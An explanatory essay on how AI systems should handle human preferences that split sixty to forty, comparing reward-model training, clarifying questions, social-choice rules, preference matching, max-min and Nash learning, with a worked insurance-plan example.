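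The opposite filter can keep as many mistakes as real differences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a minority group by keeping only the labels that disagree with a general model of everyone's preferences. Suppose the group differs from the majority on 10 percent of pairs, its members mislabel 10 percent of pairs at random, and the general model always predicts the majority's preference correctly. Of every hundred labels, the filter keeps nine that reflect a real difference and nine mistakes on pairs where the group agrees with the majority. Labelling those eighteen pairs again would be cheap and would remove most of the mistakes.

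*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories. Most of the disagreements came from unclear tasks or differences in response style, which simple noise does not describe well. An unclear task calls for a better prompt or a clarifying question, and a difference in style may be a matter of taste, so neither is a good reason to delete the pair.

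### Would a richer noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that the field already has the tools it needs. A developer can give each annotator and each item its own parameters, and in principle such a model could capture any structure in the inconsistencies. They accept that these extensions exist, but reply that some answers don't reflect an underlying value. An annotator who rates a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may not be measuring anything, even inaccurately. Other answers are informative only if the wording stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these cases need different treatment, and that using a single noise distribution hides this need.

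The objection is right about the mathematics. If a proportion h of people have no opinion and toss a coin, a developer can write:

P(A over B) = h/2 + (1 − h)·σ(d)

But forced choices can't determine h, which could be anything from zero to 80 percent for a 60–40 pair. At 80 percent, everyone who has a preference wants the same thing, and a model that averages in the coin tosses will greatly underestimate their agreement. Adding the parameter is therefore useful only if the developer also collects data that can reveal h.

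When people have no opinion and choose at random, the standard model does little harm, since it gives the responses equal rewards. It does more harm when people without an opinion lean in one direction, such as towards longer responses. A richer model can include a term for length, but the data don't show whether to keep that term in the reward. Someone has to decide whether people choose longer responses because they find them more useful or because they have stopped reading.

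## What should an AI system do when preferences split sixty to forty?

In standard training, how often a policy gives A rather than B depends on a setting that engineers choose, and not on why the annotators split. Let β be the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the best policy. It multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. For a pair that split 60–40, the gap in score is log 1.5, so:

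odds of giving A = starting odds × 1.5^(1/β)

| Penalty weight, β | A's share if the starting model gives A and B equally often | A's share if it gives B nine times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The policy is guaranteed to match the annotators' split only if β is one and the starting model gives both responses equally often. Other settings can produce 60 percent by coincidence, as when β is 0.5 and the starting model gives A 40 percent of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, found that starting models rarely give two responses equally often. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, one usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is a cause, since a response's probability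 is calculated by multiplying together a probability for each word or part of a word. The policy's mix of responses will therefore suit a particular group of users only by luck.

### Five ways to respond

With the two insurance responses, the system could always give A, or pick at random with a 60 percent chance of A. It could ask about the person's yearly medical bills and recommend the better plan. It could show both responses and let the person pick, or adapt to the person by repeating the choice they made last time. The table gives the average loss per person, counting $5 for the time it takes to answer a question or read a second response.

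| Who the people are | Always A | Sample 60–40 | Ask about bills | Offer both | Adapt to earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better for everyone by $1,000; answers are inconsistent | $0 | $400 | $5 | $405 | $400 |
| A is better for sixty and B for forty, by $1,000 each; answers are stable | $400 | $480 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| A is better for everyone by $10; answers are inconsistent | $0 | $4 | $5 | $9 | $4 |

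Always giving A is best for the healthy adults, because their votes for B were mistakes. Sampling, offering both responses and following an earlier choice all bring those mistakes back.

In the divided group, learning which plan suits the person removes nearly all of the loss. Adapting looks best in the table, but it requires an earlier choice that predicts the person's preference on the new question, and personal reward models have so far helped little on real data.

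For people near the break-even point, even the worst action costs only $9, most of it in reading time. Either response will do, so the system can give the one that is shorter or cheaper to produce. It can also vary its answers. Someone who asks for a dinner idea every week and likes curry and pasta about equally will probably want to hear about both, and a fifty-fifty mix would serve them as well as 60–40.

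A system often won't know whether people are divided or prone to mistakes. Asking about medical bills costs $5 in every row, while always giving A can cost $400. If there is even a 2 percent chance that people are divided, always giving A has an expected cost of $8, so asking is cheaper.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the person is better off with B, G the amount at stake and c the cost of asking. Without asking, the system should give the response that is more likely to be right, and its expected loss is G times the smaller of p and 1 − p. A reliable answer removes that loss, so the system should ask when:

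G × min(p, 1 − p) > c

In the divided group, p is 0.4 and G is $1,000, so a question is worth up to $400. With $10 at stake, it would be worth $4, less than the $5 it costs to ask. Context can also make a question unnecessary. If a prompt mentions regular dialysis, p may be 0.97, and a question would then be worth $30 with $1,000 at stake but $3 with $100 at stake.

People's answers may be unreliable. If an answer identifies the right plan with probability q, following it loses (1 − q) × G on average, so in the divided group the question is worth (q − 0.6) × G. An answer that is right 80 percent of the time is worth $200, and one that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because always giving A does equally well. For people who find the plans confusing, it is therefore better to ask "How much did you spend on doctors last year?" than "Which plan do you prefer?"

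*Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule. For each possible question, the system works out how good its decision would be after each possible answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) analyses the same choice in terms of expected regret, which is $400 if the system always gives A to the divided group. The idea has a long history in software design, and according to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), Horvitz's principles for such systems already included using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking its cost into account.

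Many systems instead ask questions until their uncertainty about the user's intent falls below a threshold. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that this ignores how much the answer would improve the result. A system using a threshold would treat a 60–40 split over insurance the same as one over how to sign off an email.

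They also point out that users may correct a wrong response without being asked. If a correction costs the user $8 of effort, always giving A costs the divided group an average of 0.4 × $8, or $3.20 per user, which is less than a $5 question. Relying on corrections works for the tone of an email, but not for an insurance plan if the buyer only discovers the mistake after a year of medical bills. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method accounts for this difference. Ordinary reasoning agents did not, and they asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

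### One answer for everyone

Sometimes the system can't ask people what they need and has to treat everyone alike, for example when it writes a leaflet or a default reply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that a training loss then works as a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended one. The table compares five rules for the divided group. In the last column, the sixty people who need A have only $200 at stake, and the forty who need B still have $1,000 at stake.

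| Rule | Chance of giving A, equal stakes | Chance of giving A, unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 100% | 0% |
| Majority | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional | 60% | 60% |
| Protect the worst-off group, counting gains over the wrong plan | 50% | 83% |
| Protect the worst-off group, counting losses from the right plan | 50% | 17% |

Aouad and colleagues summarize John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for average utility. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences over gambles follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. He also assumed that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. The only rule that meets these conditions ranks outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. It is also the only rule in the table that switches to B when the stakes are unequal.

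Average utility does not depend on how benefits are distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that average utility is the same in a world where half the people have a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0 as in one where everybody has 0.5. Averaging also requires a common measure of how much each person has at stake. Dollars are a rough measure for insurance, but votes for A or B don't measure stakes at all, as the example of sixty small gains and forty large losses showed.

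Majority rule avoids that problem because it needs only one vote from each person. With two options, nobody can gain by voting against their preference or by exaggerating how much they care. But the same forty people may lose every vote, however much is at stake for them. The rule is also unstable near an even split. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that a tiny change in support can switch the policy from always giving one response to always giving the other. If 51 percent of people prefer A, a sample of a hundred will contain fewer than fifty of them about 38 percent of the time. This hardly matters when everyone is nearly indifferent, but when people have strong opposing preferences, it determines who loses $1,000.

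Proportional treatment is equivalent to choosing a person at random and giving everyone that person's favourite, which social choice theorists call a random dictatorship. Each group gets its way in proportion to its size, and Kim and colleagues show that no group can get more than its share by misreporting its preferences. However, fewer people get the response they prefer. Always giving A serves 60 percent of the divided group, while a 60–40 mix serves 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent. Someone who asks the same question ten times will also get conflicting advice.

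Nash welfare provides a deeper justification for the 60–40 mix. Some economists judge outcomes by this measure, the product of people's utilities, which falls sharply when anyone has very little. If people get zero utility from the plan they don't prefer, the product for a policy that chooses A with probability p is proportional to p⁶⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is largest at p = 0.6, however much each group values its preferred plan.

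The argument for sampling depends on counting a chance of the right response as a benefit. Once the system has drawn one response for everyone, either forty or sixty people have zero utility, so the product is zero too. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) measures welfare after the outcome is known, using a formula with one parameter that shifts the measure from average utility through Nash welfare to the welfare of the worst-off person. Under this measure, a lottery can never score higher than the better of its two responses, so the case for sampling depends on whether a fair chance has value in itself.

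The case for protecting the worst-off group is that a large majority shouldn't be able to impose a heavy loss on a small minority. But the rule doesn't account for how many people are in each group. If 99 people needed A, one needed B and the stakes were equal, it would still give each response half the time. The table also shows that the rule's result depends on where utility is set to zero. If utility measures gains, a small chance of B already serves the forty well, because B is worth so much to them. If it measures losses, even a small chance of A serves them badly. Someone has to decide which description is right before applying the rule.

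Such rules also need more than one vote per person. Halpern and colleagues point out that a single comparison doesn't distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences, so it can't show which response a more egalitarian rule should favour.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues designed a training method that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preference probabilities. They replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, equal to minus the logarithm of the response's probability. With two responses, training then maximizes:

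0.405p − p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The maximum is where log(p/(1 − p)) equals 0.405, so the policy gives A 60 percent of the time, regardless of the starting model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus of this kind matches the preference probabilities of every reward model, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the result.

The method failed at first on language models because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a bonus for variety rewards those too. OPT-1.3B, a small model, stopped producing readable sentences. The revised method solved this by applying the bonus only to responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keeping the usual penalty for the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced a measure of the mismatch between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match. Average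 response length rose from 108 to 254 tokens, or word pieces.

Matching applies to each wording rather than to the advice it contains. If the policy can also produce a reworded copy of B, A's share falls to 43 percent, as it does under Luce's rule. A language model can phrase the same recommendation in thousands of ways, so the share of users who hear about the low-premium plan may be far from 60 percent.

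Kim and colleagues avoid some of this by estimating what share of people rank each response first. That share can't exceed the response's lowest share in any comparison. In the earlier example with a slightly worse copy of B, the limits are 60 percent for A, 40 for B and zero for the copy. These add up to 100, so they must be the true shares. With other patterns, the comparisons leave a range of possible shares. They also assume that every annotator has a fixed ranking, so their method would treat the healthy adults' mistakes as the preferences of a real minority.

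Preference matching has the same weakness, because it would recommend the worse plan to 40 percent of the healthy adults indefinitely. It makes most sense when a developer wants a model to imitate a population, for instance to simulate survey answers. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If the chain asks which one customers prefer, though, the most useful reply is that 60 percent prefer the vegan dish. Recommending that dish in 60 percent of conversations would hide the split from each person who asks.

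### Max-min training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that protects the worst-off group. The method sorts annotators into groups and learns a reward function for each. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that reward.

In one experiment, 80 percent of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short reviews. Training on a single reward function produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. In larger tests, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different preferences. When the majority was ten times the size of the minority, the single reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices and 42 percent of the minority's.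 The resulting policy beat the untrained model 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. With max-min training, these win rates were 57.5 and 60 percent. They have standard errors of about seven points because each test used only 50 prompts, but the minority also did better with max-min training on the other two datasets.

A review can be both positive and short, but no single response can recommend both insurance plans as the best choice. If the stakes are equal, max-min training would produce each response half the time, apart from the effect of the penalty. It also has the problem of setting zero, because adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit the data equally well but could change which group looks worst off.

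Grouping people mistakenly is especially harmful here. About nine in a hundred healthy adults picked the worse plan in at least four of five pairs. If the method put them in a separate group, it could give their apparent preference as much influence as that of the other ninety-one. Half of all users would then get the wrong plan, an average loss of $500.

### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the search for an unbeatable policy as a game between two policies that each give one response, and the policy whose response people prefer wins. If one policy gives A with probability p and its opponent with probability q, the first wins with probability:

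0.5 + 0.1 × (p − q)

Raising p always helps, so the solution is to give A every time. Nash learning therefore gives the same result as majority rule for this pair, despite its strong worst-case guarantee on average utility.

Munos and colleagues present their method as better suited to diverse preferences, and their example shows when that is true. In it, three types of people each care about only one pair of responses, and their combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, the Nash policy gives the three responses 35, 35 and 30 percent of the time, while maximizing a learned reward always gives the same one. The Nash policy mixes responses only because each one loses to another. In a two-way split, no response beats A, so the Nash policy always gives A.

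Changing the game's payoffs does not solve this. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider games in which a 60 percent win rate can be worth more or less than 0.6. They show that the solution is still to give A every time, as long as a majority win is worth at least as much as a tie and a majority loss is worth less than a tie. They also prove that no smooth payoff function can guarantee a policy that matches people's preference shares.

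### Offering several responses

A system that shows several responses doesn't have to choose between groups. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) quantify the benefit by comparing a model that offers k responses to each prompt, from which the user picks a favourite, with a rival that offers one. The first model has (k, f(k))-robust alignment if, for every prompt and every possible rival, the probability that a randomly chosen user likes their favourite of the k responses at least as much as the rival's response is at least f(k). Asymptotic universal alignment means that f(k) approaches one as k grows.

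The main result is that there is always a policy that achieves a rate of k/(k + 1) when the system draws k responses from it independently, and that no method can guarantee more in general. Two responses guarantee 67 percent, three guarantee 75 and nine guarantee 90.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. By symmetry, there is an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, so each wins at most one time in k + 1. If another policy could beat k draws from this one more often than that, a player could do better by switching to it, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

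Nash learning gains little from extra draws because it keeps producing the majority's favourite. In the divided group, forty people in a hundred would still prefer B to ten copies of A. Cai and Zheng's approach adds some variety. If ties between identical responses are broken at random, its best policy for two draws produces A with 80 percent probability on each draw, so a person who needs B would see it in only 36 percent of conversations. Showing one response of each kind would serve everyone, so independent draws are more useful when the system doesn't know the main alternatives in advance.

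A high win rate also does not always mean users are better off. Cai and Zheng's result covers people who choose inconsistently, including those who follow Luce's rule with fresh noise for each response. Under that rule, someone who chooses A over B 60 percent of the time will choose one of two identical copies of A over B 75 percent of the time, so the win rate rises even though the advice is the same.

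The guarantee assumes that the user, or a program acting for them, can pick the best response. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read many responses and that such programs make errors. If a policy designed for four draws produces only two, its guaranteed rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. Cai and Zheng have not yet tested the method on language models.

### When the majority should not decide

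Someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Response A says yes in a clear and friendly paragraph. Response B warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. Even if 60 percent of annotators prefer A, the system should give B every time. A proportional policy would give dangerous advice in most conversations, and a majority policy would give it in all of them. Xiao and colleagues accept a limit of this kind and ask for preference matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

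Annotators' votes can be good evidence about facts. If a hundred people are each right 60 percent of the time and make their errors independently, a 60–40 vote favours the majority's answer by odds of about 3,300 to one. But errors about medicine are rarely independent. If most annotators share a misconception, or like the same reassuring tone, a hundred votes may be little better evidence than one. A developer should check medical answers against references or with pharmacists, and trust those checks over the vote.

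Harm to other people is a separate reason to set a majority aside. Annotators who prefer to pour old paint down the drain may understand the consequences, but nobody asked the people downstream. The system should count those people's losses even when the choice is a close call for the annotators.

Developers can also abuse the power to overrule people, or use it on questions where they merely disagree with the majority. Overruling people is easiest to defend when others can check the claim, or when the harm would fall on people who have not agreed to bear it. Many serious decisions are also partly the user's to make. Two patients with the same condition may reasonably differ about an operation that offers a good chance of less pain and a small chance of paralysis. The system should tell both patients about the same risks, even if annotators preferred a more comforting version, and then ask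 each what matters most to them.
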